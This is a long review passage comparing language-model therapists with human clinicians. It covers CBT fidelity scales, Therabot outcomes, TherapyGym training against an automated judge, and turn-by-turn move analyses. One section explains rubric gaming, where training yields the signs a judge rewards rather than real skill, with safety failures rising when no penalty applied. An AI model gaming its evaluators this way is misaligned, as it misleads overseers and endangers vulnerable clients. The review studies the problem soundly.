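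The design does show that a model can write a fitting next line when the conversation so far is good. Conducting the conversation is harder, and Jha and colleagues cite lower scores from live conversations. Oster and colleagues had GPT-4o hold 45-minute MI conversations with human actors, and it averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". Jha and colleagues think Oster's simpler prompt may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its low scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of current models' ability.

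### Good structure and weak collaboration

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared whole CBT sessions and found that a prompted model was better organised than human counsellors but worse at working with the client. Volunteer peer counsellors from a text-based support platform, who had 25 to 40 hours of training, developed the prompt over more than a year and 109 practice sessions. In those sessions they played the client, using problems from their own lives. The researchers then rebuilt 27 real sessions between users and human counsellors with the model. At each step, they gave it the original user's message that best answered its latest question. Three licensed psychologists rated all 54 sessions on the CTRS without being told which ones used the model.

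| CTRS item (0 to 6) | Human peer counsellors | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Pacing | 3.65 | 3.4 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Application of techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Collaboration | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Iftikhar and colleagues say the model followed CBT procedure more closely than the human counsellors did. It kept to the topic, taught the CBT model of thoughts and feelings, and moved steadily towards reframing the user's negative thought. The human counsellors chatted, talked about themselves and often forgot to set an agenda. But the model had its lowest score on guided discovery, the item closest to Padesky's idea of letting clients reach their own conclusions. It explained concepts at length, told users which thinking error they were making, and offered solutions without asking for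 theirs. One psychologist compared its style to that of trainees, whose supervisors tell them to "paint by numbers" before they learn to work more freely.

This looks like surface imitation, although some of the rigidity came from the prompt, which told the model to go through thoughts, feelings, behaviours and reappraisal in that order. The reconstruction also put the model at a disadvantage, because there was no real answer to any question the human counsellor hadn't asked. But that doesn't explain every failure. When a user with panic attacks mentioned having a child, the human counsellor worked out that he had recently become a father and felt new cultural pressure to provide, while the model never asked about it. The model also handled danger poorly. When users mentioned depression or self-harm, it ended the session abruptly without referring them to a crisis line, which one of the psychologists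 called abandonment.

The peer counsellors worked with models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that CTRS raters can give the same therapist a fair mark for structure and a poor one for guided discovery. The uniform lead that Limbic found for its own system is therefore not just an artifact of the scale.

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between ratings and comments. The researchers wrote five fictitious messages from patients in an internet-based CBT programme for functional somatic disorder, in which people have persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. For each message, they obtained one reply from a psychologist who had worked in the programme and one from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model run on their own computers with a short version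 of the treatment protocol in its prompt. The 54 raters, most of them experienced clinicians, didn't know who had written which reply.

The model and the psychologists each averaged 4.13 out of 5 for adherence to the protocol. Their ratings for overall quality were also about equal, and the model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08). Yet the raters who added comments tended to describe the model's replies as polished but generic, impersonal and unconnected to the message they answered. Some found the empathy excessive and thought it left the patient too little challenged, which might reinforce the patient's avoidance. The raters who commented more often praised the psychologists for concrete, personal suggestions about what to do differently.

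The two results are easier to reconcile given the wording of the adherence item, on which raters judged whether the information in the reply "aligns with the treatment protocol". A generic reply can contain only correct information and still fail a particular patient, for example by comforting someone whom the protocol would have encouraged to try an activity they had been avoiding. Lamm and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comments, since only 30 of the raters wrote any and people are more likely to comment when they have a complaint. Each exchange was also a single message and reply, so raters could not see whether the model would have become more specific later.

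Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that a language model performed about as well as human practitioners overall but struggled to apply specific treatment techniques consistently.

### Symptom change in people who use chatbots

A clinic might reasonably not care whether a chatbot follows a therapeutic method if its clients got better. The best-known evidence that clients can improve is the trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on expert-curated mental health dialogues and based the chatbot on newer forms of CBT. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts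 to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that after four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression, fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.93 and 4.22. A drop of 5 points is large enough to matter clinically. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations at four weeks, differences that researchers conventionally call large. Participants sent an average of 260 messages and reported a working alliance with the chatbot (a bond and an agreement on goals and tasks) comparable to that of outpatients with a human therapist.

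Because the trial was randomised, access to Therabot probably caused the additional improvement, but the trial cannot show which part of Therabot was responsible. People on the waiting list received no chatbot, so the groups differed in company, daily attention and the knowledge that treatment had begun, as well as in CBT procedures. Participants knew which group they were in. The researchers also read Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response. Heinz and colleagues did not set out to isolate the method. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes them on the promise of chatbots that combine evidence-based techniques with "important nonspecific factors contributing to psychotherapy outcomes".

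Limbic has outcome data from a much larger group. Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations between the company's app and 8,920 people. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were patients in the English health service's talking therapy programme who used the app alongside a human therapist. Over roughly ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the clinical reasoning layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure.

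This pattern is consistent with the layer making the app follow CBT more closely, but nobody assigned users to high or low exposure. The layer does most during structured therapeutic sessions and little during open conversation, so the people with high exposure were largely those who chose structured sessions. They may have been more motivated or less severely ill, and either would raise their chance of recovery regardless of what the app did. The health service patients also had a human therapist, whose work contributed to whether they recovered.

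### Fidelity and outcome among human therapists

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies of human therapists and found almost no relationship between how closely or how skilfully therapists followed a method and how their clients fared. The correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. Even the larger figure means that competence accounted for only about half of one per cent of the differences in outcome. If following the method were what made clients better, closer adherence should have produced better results. Webb and colleagues thought that adherence and competence might play little role in these therapies, but they cautioned that results varied too much between studies for the averages to be relied on.

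A larger update by Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, found 62 studies. Adherence still showed no significant association with outcome. Competence now correlated with outcome at 0.17, but only in studies whose analysis ignored the fact that several clients shared a therapist. A few studies had rated treatment integrity, which in this review combines adherence, competence and differentiation from other therapies. Integrity correlated with outcome at 0.15 or 0.23, depending on the type of analysis. Power and colleagues suspect that some early studies found no association because they measured fidelity crudely, for instance by counting how often the therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation.

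Adherence to the prescribed procedures does not predict client outcomes on average, but therapists' competence in using them does slightly. Power and colleagues include appropriateness in their definition of competence, so this is roughly what one would expect if procedures help only when they suit the client's state. But therapists also earn higher competence ratings for warmth and rapport. In the review by Webb and colleagues, the link between competence and outcome was smaller in studies that controlled for the alliance, so some of the benefit may come from the therapeutic relationship.

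These correlations might understate the value of following a method, partly because therapists in a trial or a good clinic may all be above the level of skill that matters. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied 85 patients in Stockholm. The patients improved considerably, and neither the adherence nor the competence of their therapists predicted by how much. But all of the therapists had training in CBT and 76% had passed the threshold for competence, so comparing them with one another won't reveal whether following the method matters.

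Therapists also respond to how treatment is going. A therapist may leave out half the manual when a client recovers quickly, but work through every procedure when a client is stuck. Adherence would then correlate with worse outcomes even if each procedure had helped. Most important for language models, on an adherence scale that records how much of a procedure took place, the procedure gets the same score whether or not it came at the right moment. The near-zero correlation between adherence and outcomes is therefore weak evidence about functional adherence, which depends on timing.

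If clients of human therapists recover at similar rates whether or not the therapist sticks to the manual, then the recovery of Therabot's users is very weak evidence that Therabot stuck to one.

### Warmth, attention and expectation

Common factors are the helpful features that most therapies share, and a chatbot can supply several of them without following any method. If someone with moderate depression joins a trial during a bad month, some of their improvement would come anyway, because bad months tend to pass. The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points without a chatbot. Being told that treatment has started also gives the person hope, which may lead them to get up earlier or call a friend. A daily message asking how things are going gets them to describe their day and notice what went well. A warm reply makes it easier to admit to something shameful and to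 come back the next day. None of these effects requires the chatbot to ask for evidence or for a conclusion at the right time.

The alliance is the most studied of these factors. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) covers 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, including patients in internet-based therapy, and reports that the alliance is related to success whatever the therapist's school. For CBT, Bergvall and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 72 studies that found a correlation of 0.20 between alliance and outcome. This is also small, but larger than anything Webb and colleagues found for fidelity. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, participants in the Therabot trial said they could trust and communicate with the chatbot about as well as with a professional. Their sense of a relationship could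 explain part of the improvement, although clients who are already getting better may also come to like their therapist more.

Defenders of specific methods reply that averages over all therapies and disorders hide ingredients that do matter. Power and colleagues found that the link between fidelity and outcome varied in strength with the diagnosis and the type of therapy. Defenders also cite a smaller meta-analysis of CBT alone, by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. If the figure for depression is right, differences in competence account for about 14% of the differences in outcome among depressed clients, compared with half of one per cent in the earlier review. But that figure rests on a handful of studies, since the whole meta-analysis included only seven.

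Experiments on single components of therapy support the same conclusion. *Different components of cognitive behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (2024) reports randomised trials of brief exercises taken from therapy. Setting goals made people less sensitive to effort when they decided whether to act for a reward. Cognitive restructuring made people less inclined to blame themselves for everyday misfortunes. Neither exercise had the other's effect. If this carries over to treatment, a chatbot that keeps offering balanced thoughts to someone who can't face getting out of bed is using a real component of CBT, but the wrong one for that person. However, the experiments measured changes in how people think and decide, which are not the same as recovery. Another reason for caution is that, in the evidence Berwian and colleagues collected, restructuring often added little to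 treatment for depression.

The argument for specific ingredients is easiest to make where kindness and the method call for opposite replies. Someone with panic attacks who avoids trains may write to a chatbot from the platform, receive a sympathetic reply saying it is fine to go home, and feel better within minutes. They might rate the conversation highly and report a good alliance. But exposure therapy would have had them board the train, and they will be no more able to do so next week. Their depression score could still fall if having someone to write to made them feel less lonely.

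## Automated judges and training on fidelity scores

An automated judge can score thousands of sessions, so developers can also use its ratings to train a model to get higher fidelity scores. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did this for CBT in *TherapyGym*. A model trained this way might learn the method or just the signs that raters look for.

### How TherapyGym trains a therapist

Each simulated client in TherapyGym has a CBT case profile listing a life history, core beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping. One profile describes a man who gets excited about new projects, loses confidence and drops them, which confirms his belief that he is worthless. The therapist is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Its prompt does little more than describe it as a professional CBT therapist and instruct it to be concise. The client and therapist each write five messages, which Huang and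 colleagues consider roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judges the whole transcript. It scores the CTRS items from 0 to 6 and flags four kinds of safety failure: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe trouble with daily functioning. Nine of the 11 items count towards the reward:

reward = sum of the nine item scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

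A session that scored 3 on every item and had one safety failure would earn 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4.

During training, the therapist model holds four separate conversations with the same client. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares their rewards and makes the therapist's messages in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Each conversation gets only one reward, so every message in it gets the same credit, including any bad ones. The main run used 17,920 conversations and cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

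To validate the judge, two licensed CBT practitioners, both co-authors, gave 993 ratings of 116 simulated sessions. The judge's rank correlation with their ratings averaged 0.56, where 1 means identical order. On the 23 sessions that both practitioners rated, their rankings correlated at 0.58, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge's correlation with the practitioners was lowest on the agenda item, at 0.30.

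The practitioners then rated 20 sessions from each model without knowing which was which and, like the automated judge, scored the trained model higher. The average score rose from 0.15 for the untrained model to 0.57 for the trained one, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.57 is about 3.4 points per item, slightly below the 3.6 implied by the usual cut-off for competence. An outside clinician who rated 20 of these sessions blind found a larger rise, from 0.19 to 0.69.

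### What the model learned

Huang and colleagues left two items out of the reward, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, because the practitioners agreed on them too little. These items are arguably the closest to the method itself. The decision was close, since interpersonal effectiveness stayed in with an agreement of 0.37, and with only 23 sessions, each of these figures is very uncertain. As a result, the model was never directly rewarded for letting a client reach their own conclusion.

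The judge still scored all 11 items when Huang and colleagues tested the model on new client profiles.

| CTRS item | Agreement between experts | In the reward? | Judge's score before training | Judge's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | no | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 | no | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | yes | 0.61 | 0.78 |
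| Key cognitions or behaviours | 0.41 | yes | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | yes | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | yes | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | yes | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | yes | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | yes | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Homework | 0.70 | yes | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Pacing | 0.72 | yes | 0.19 | 0.60 |

The two unrewarded items rose more than any others, and they also rose steeply with two client simulators not used in training. This is the best evidence in the study that the model learned something more general than how to score on nine items. A simple halo effect wouldn't explain it, because a general bias toward the therapist should have raised the homework score too. However, experts agree least on these two items, and Huang and colleagues report expert ratings after training only for the nine rewarded ones, so nobody has confirmed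 that a clinician would see the same rise in guided discovery.

The published transcripts contain evidence for both answers. In one, a client says that a project has fallen apart. The trained model asks what specifically happened, and the client mentions trying to make it perfect. The model asks for one moment when the client thought "This has to be perfect" and what happened next. The client remembers believing that one more line of code would fix everything, and the model asks what they feared would happen if it didn't. Each question uses what the client has just said, as Padesky recommends. But when the client answers that they felt judged, the model suggests that the real fear might be of being left out, which nobody had mentioned, and Young and Beck would probably call this clairvoyance.

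In another transcript, a client describes anxiety about intimacy, and the trained model replies, "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support." Huang and colleagues mark this as agenda setting, partly under the heading of checking what the client wants from the session. The sentence contains no question and could open a conversation about any problem. Two replies later, the model tells the client that they are catastrophizing, "assuming the worst without evidence", although it never asked for any evidence. This closely resembles the reply about mind reading at the party.

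The model could already produce much of this behaviour without further training. When Huang and colleagues used the judge's feedback to improve only the prompt, the average over all 11 items rose from 0.20 to 0.47, about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Fine-tuning the model to imitate human CBT therapists' turns lowered the average to 0.14. Copying single turns may teach a small model little about conducting a session, or the judge may give low scores to the way human therapists talk.

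### How training can game a rubric

Suppose that in one of four conversations with the same client, the therapist opens by announcing a focus, and the judge gives it 2 points for agenda instead of 0. That conversation earns an extra 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, so the opening becomes more likely. The same opening also earns points with later clients who have different problems. The algorithm compares only conversations with the same client, so it does not detect that the therapist says the same thing to all of them. A fixed response that earns a few points every time is easier to learn than one that depends on what the client has said.

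This is rubric gaming, in which training produces the visible signs that a rubric rewards without the quality they are supposed to indicate. Some of the rewarded items discourage it, since a stock opening that ignores the client's actual worry should score lower on understanding and strategy if the judge notices.

Huang and colleagues found that the judge does not simply reward CBT vocabulary. They inserted CBT phrases into two or three of the therapist's messages in each of 320 sessions, which more than tripled the number of such phrases. The judge's average score barely changed, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the messages longer didn't raise it either. But training is a much more thorough search than inserting phrases by hand, and Huang and colleagues accept that it could find subtler ways to inflate the score.

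Their own safety experiment contains a likely example. The average rate of safety failures was 38% before training. It fell to 13% after training with a safety penalty, but rose to 43% after training without one. Training without the penalty taught the model to look more skilled but did not make it safer.

The checks in the study used other judges, an outside clinician, other simulated clients and unrewarded items, but they all relied on the CTRS and on ten-message conversations with a simulated client. A different scale would be a harder test. If the model has learned CBT, its scores should also rise on a scale whose wording was not used in training, such as one that measures specific therapist behaviours.

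Asking the model to use a different therapy would test whether its choices depend on the method. If told to use motivational interviewing with a smoker, it should stop labelling thinking errors and draw out the smoker's own reasons for quitting. If it kept announcing a focus and labelling thinking errors, the training would have taught it only a habit that suits CBT raters. Real clients would be the most demanding test, because they can reject the agenda, misunderstand the question or come back without having done the homework.

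### Comparing models with human therapists

The judge's scores can't support a comparison between models and human counsellors. Taken literally, they would mean that the best model Huang and colleagues tested is twice as good as skilled humans. That model averaged 0.83 on ten client profiles, while the same judge gave human counsellors an average of only 0.41 on 110 sessions labelled as high quality and 0.13 on 23 labelled as low quality.

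The human sessions come from AnnoMI, a public collection of transcribed videos that demonstrate good and bad motivational interviewing (MI). Counsellors practising MI have no reason to set a CBT agenda or assign CBT homework, and they scored 0.16 and 0.14 on those items. The difference in method can't fully explain the lower human scores, because understanding matters in any therapy, and on that item Gemini scored 0.95 and the good human sessions 0.62. The models may have been more understanding. The judge may also score empathy spelled out in writing higher than a few well-chosen words spoken on video.

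Good MI sessions scored higher than bad ones on all 11 items of a CBT scale, including the application of CBT techniques (0.29 against 0.03). The judge's CBT scores evidently depend in part on whether the counselling is good, whatever the method.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on the judge. For the same 30 sessions by the untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average of 0.19, DeepSeek-R1 0.31 and o3-mini 0.44. This means o3-mini scored a small model that mostly offers reassurance about as high as Claude scored good human sessions. But all three judges scored the trained model much higher than the untrained one, so the finding that training raised scores doesn't depend on which of them is used.

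### How far judges agree with experts

Real sessions are harder to judge than ten short messages. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on transcripts of hour-long CBT sessions with people who had psychosis. The models answered 60 yes-or-no items about what the therapist did. Two expert supervisors agreed at a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best automated judges agreed with the experts at 0.46 to 0.50. A frontier model might do better, since these models were small enough to run locally to protect patients' privacy.

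Pillai and colleagues then applied one of these judges to a trial in which a single therapist delivered both CBT and a supportive comparison treatment. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher for key cognitions, choice of interventions, homework and social skills training, and higher but not significantly so for guided discovery. The judge's scores therefore distinguished the two treatments, but mostly on features such as homework that are easy to see in a transcript.

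More capable judges do not necessarily rate more like experts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese three times, on four MI qualities and overall quality. Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions. On a five-point scale, the judges scored overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts. Agreement between a judge's repeated ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 depending on the judge and the quality, and judges with consistent ratings were not necessarily close to the experts.

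Developers can still use a generous judge to rank models if it puts them in the same order as human raters do. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of a chatbot for acceptance and commitment therapy, the judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65 where human raters gave 5.30, but it ranked the systems in the same order. In the study by Kiuchi and colleagues, the judges' order sometimes differed from the experts'. The experts gave sessions with a minimal prompt 2.4 for overall quality and sessions with a structured prompt 3.2, while GPT-5.5 gave them 4.6 and 4.1. Fable 5 also scored the minimal prompt higher. Training on either judge's overall rating would have pushed the counsellor towards the sessions that the experts rated lower. All four judges agreed with the experts that the structured prompt was better on partnership, empathy and cultivating change talk, so narrow questions seem safer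 than an overall rating. In their stated reasons, the judges often praised respectful tone, orderly structure and quick planning, while the experts complained of shallow reflection and directiveness.

Some studies report far better agreement. Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026), found agreement of 0.93 for CBT and 0.96 for MI between an automated judge and the consensus of 16 human raters. But they had instructed the simulated therapists to behave like novices, intermediates or experts, and the CBT averages ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 out of 6. High agreement is easy to achieve when sessions differ this much. In addition, thirteen of the raters came from an online participant pool and were not clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) provides stronger favourable evidence. Its two automated judges agreed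 with the average of two experts at 0.63 to 0.72 on three qualities of emotional support, better than lay raters did.

Adding more automated judges is a weaker check than it seems. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), three automated judges rated written case descriptions and agreed with one another almost perfectly, even on items where they diverged from the clinicians. When o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 agree with Claude on TherapyGym, some of that agreement may reflect a bias that language models share. The outside clinician's ratings are better evidence, although they cover only 20 sessions.

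Expert ratings are also an unreliable standard. In the Japanese study, any two experts would have agreed poorly on most qualities (0.20 to 0.26) and hardly at all on softening sustain talk (0.03), probably in part because they had no formal training as MITI coders. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts agreed at close to chance level on the best strategy for a given message. Automated judges can't match a consensus that experts don't have, so they should be most trustworthy on items where trained raters already agree, which are mostly the visible procedures.

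### Clients who cooperate too readily

Most of these results also depend on the simulated clients. TherapyGym's client design comes from Patient-ψ, a simulator built for training therapists. In *PatientAct* (2026), human raters gave Patient-ψ 4.0 out of 5 for staying in character but 3.0 for the quality of its resistance. The experts who rated the Japanese sessions gave the simulated clients an average of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive.

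A judge can give a counsellor a high score for softening sustain talk because a client this compliant produces none. The client's manner also changes what the therapist does. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) reports that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing the same part, and that counsellors responded by reflecting facts more and facilitating the conversation less. In CBT, a client who answers every question with a neatly phrased automatic thought would make almost any line of questioning look well chosen.

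Simulated clients follow their instructions. Experts in *DiaCBT* (2025) rated them as very accurate to their case profiles, and in TherapyGym, a human annotator matched all 40 test conversations to the right one of ten profiles. But a simulated client can fit its profile without resembling a real person. According to *The Average Patient* (2026), existing benchmarks check whether a simulated patient looks plausible to a rater, not whether its answers match those of real respondents. In that paper, simulated patients' answers to symptom questionnaires were concentrated at whatever severity the prompt implied. TherapyGym's pool of 13,093 profiles may therefore contain less variety than its size suggests.

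Researchers can build more friction into simulated therapy. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated client a hidden state that records how strained the relationship with the counsellor is. One client, Marcus, is afraid of going to the cinema alone and expects people to judge him for it. He withdraws if the counsellor presses him for details after he hesitates, but stays engaged if the counsellor explains why details might help and lets him choose how much to say. A judge found some difficulty in the relationship in 124 of the 228 resulting sessions, but in no more than 18 sessions from any of five earlier collections of simulated therapy.

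The counsellor in this system, which sees only the conversation, detected 57 of 59 serious ruptures within two turns and raised a false alarm in 0.5% of the exchanges without one. It then stopped the CBT work, asked what had gone wrong and changed its plan. With Marcus, it admitted that it had kept pressing him for specific thoughts, and it let him sketch the fear in his own way. This is closer to functional adherence than anything a total CTRS score can show, because the counsellor changed its approach when the client was strained. Some of this behaviour comes from ordinary program code, which decides when a repair begins and what steps it includes. A real client might also say that everything was fine and then not come back, and Chai and colleagues warn that their clients show strain more clearly than real people do.

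## What models do turn by turn compared with clinicians

A fidelity score covers a whole session and can't show which replies produced it. Researchers learn more by labelling every therapist turn with the moves it contains and comparing models with clinicians. Baldo and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, using ten types of move that five psychologists had labelled with an average agreement of 0.627. Baldo and colleagues all work at Sword Health, a digital health company that could presumably use the results in its products.

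The clinicians' sessions came from transcripts of CBT and closely related therapies. In one condition, the model received a transcript up to a therapist turn and wrote that turn, as in the benchmark by Jha and colleagues. In the other, it led whole sessions with 40 fictional clients played by another model. An automated classifier labelled the turns. On human sessions, its labels matched the psychologists' labels (0.644) slightly better than the psychologists' labels matched one another.

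The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | What the therapist does | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | asks for information or detail | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | reflects, validates or summarises | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | suggests a meaning or cause the client hasn't mentioned | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
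| Challenge | tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Psychoeducation | explains how a problem or treatment works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Skill building | teaches or rehearses a skill in the session | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Action planning | agrees on a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Goal setting | chooses what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Support for change | strengthens hope or motivation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
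| Process alignment | checks or repairs how the two are working together | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

### Exercises that models continue but rarely start

When the models continued clinicians' sessions, they taught or rehearsed skills (the "skill building" row) nearly as often as the clinicians did. When they led alone, they did so in about one turn in 330. Baldo and colleagues explain that an exercise such as a role-play usually takes several turns. The models continued exercises that a clinician had proposed or begun, but hardly ever began one themselves.

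In one session, a client who has put off a decision about pay rates agrees to return to the subject. The clinician asks the client to imagine that the deadline has come and that they have just announced the new rates. Models wrote 18 replies at the same point, and in 16 of them the models only asked a question, such as what the client feared people would think. That question is reasonable in CBT because it could bring out an automatic thought, but it keeps the client talking about the situation, whereas the clinician had the client start to face it.

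Once the exercise is under way, the next line is fairly easy to predict from the transcript. For example, after the client describes the scene, the therapist asks what is going through their mind. But to start the exercise, the therapist has to judge that they and the client have talked enough, that this client is ready, and that practice would now help more than another question. Functional adherence depends on judgements like these. A model that had learned what CBT exercises look like in text, but not when to use them, would produce the pattern in the table.

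The system prompt may also have contributed to the drop. It didn't name CBT or any other method, and it limited each turn to two sentences and one action. It listed asking a question, reflecting and proposing a focus as actions, but not teaching a skill. The prompt can't explain the drop by itself, because the models had the same prompt when they continued clinicians' sessions. In those sessions, though, an exercise already in progress may have influenced the models more than the prompt did.

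The clinicians' sessions may also contain more exercises than ordinary therapy does, because the collection includes demonstrations for training therapists and the researchers removed transcripts that illustrated the therapy poorly. The result is good evidence that these models rarely start exercises by default, but it doesn't show that they would ignore an instruction to do CBT.

### Too many questions and too little teaching

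The models asked questions in more than twice as many turns as the clinicians did when continuing the clinicians' sessions. Baldo and colleagues found many places where the models kept asking about a subject after the client had given enough detail to move on. In one opening exchange, a client says that their marriage has ended and that they feel very low and anxious. The clinician suggests starting with the depression. Of 16 replies from models, 14 only ask for more information, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

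The models asked fewer questions when they led alone, and GPT-5.6 Terra nearly halved its rate. They reflected more instead, and they offered interpretations about four times as often as the clinicians. The coding manual counts a remark as an interpretation only if it makes a claim the client has not made, so the models were often supplying the insight for the client, which Padesky advises against. The psychologists' agreement on interpretation was only 0.45, but a fourfold difference is probably too large to be explained by inconsistent labelling.

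Teaching was rare in both conditions. The clinicians explained something about the problem or the treatment in about one turn in 19, and the models did so in one in 125 when they continued the same sessions. But GPT-5.6 Terra taught much more often than the other models when it led alone. The three models evidently differ in style, and GLM 5.2 was the closest to the clinicians overall.

The timing of moves could differ even where the totals were similar. In one session, a human therapist suggested a next step about two-fifths of the way through, explored new material for some 55 turns, and returned to planning near the end. In another, GLM 5.2 worked on plans five times between 53% and 69% of the way through, covering a sketch, a call to a doctor and which day to make it. Planning before exploring what stands in the way can produce a list of tasks that the client never does, though a therapist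 might have good reason to plan that often with a particular client.

### Offering the moves as tools

Many current models can call tools while working on a reply. These are functions, usually for searching or running code. Baldo and colleagues turned each move into a tool and required the model to call at least one before every turn. Each tool had a description of when to use the move and when to avoid it, and after the call the model received short instructions for writing that kind of turn. In a separate condition, the researchers put the same descriptions in the system prompt and offered no tools.

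The gap between each model and the clinicians is the average difference, in percentage points, in how often the two used each move.

| Model | No list of moves | List in the system prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The tools roughly halved the average gap, while listing the moves in the prompt did little, so the list alone was evidently not enough to change how the models behaved. However, the tools forced the model to choose a move at every turn and then gave it extra guidance on carrying it out. The prompt did neither, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

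Most of the improvement came from replacing questions with reflections. In the clinicians' sessions, the tools reduced the share of turns with a question from 64.4% to 44.1% and doubled the share with a reflection to 36.4%. The share with psychoeducation rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%. When the models led alone, skill building rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still less than a quarter of the clinicians' rate. The models now had skill building as an option at every turn, so its omission from the prompt can't be the only reason they rarely used it.

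A model could also match the clinicians' totals by choosing moves at random in the right proportions. Agreement at individual turns is better evidence that it chose them for a reason. Baldo and colleagues drew four replies from the model at each point and checked whether at least one contained a move that most of the psychologists had seen in the clinician's turn. This happened 55% of the time without tools and 63% with them. Agreement with the clinicians' choices therefore improved somewhat, but much less than the change in totals might suggest.

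Baldo and colleagues warn that behaving more like a clinician doesn't prove a model is competent or safe. They aimed to describe what models do and didn't measure whether any client would benefit.

### From too much advice to too many questions

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite faults in an earlier study, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models practise motivational interviewing, sorted the models' behaviour into 13 types, and compared it with 259 human sessions that other researchers had labelled as high or low quality. Therapists in the high-quality sessions asked more about the client's experiences, reflected emotions more, and did less problem-solving and teaching than those in the low-quality sessions.

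The models often resembled low-quality therapists. GPT-4 offered solutions 32 percentage points more often than the average human therapist and 27 points more often than the low-quality ones. It also taught 9 points more often and asked about experiences 14 points less often. When clients shared negative emotions, three of the four models were more likely than human therapists to respond with a solution. Chiu and colleagues suspected that preference training was the cause.

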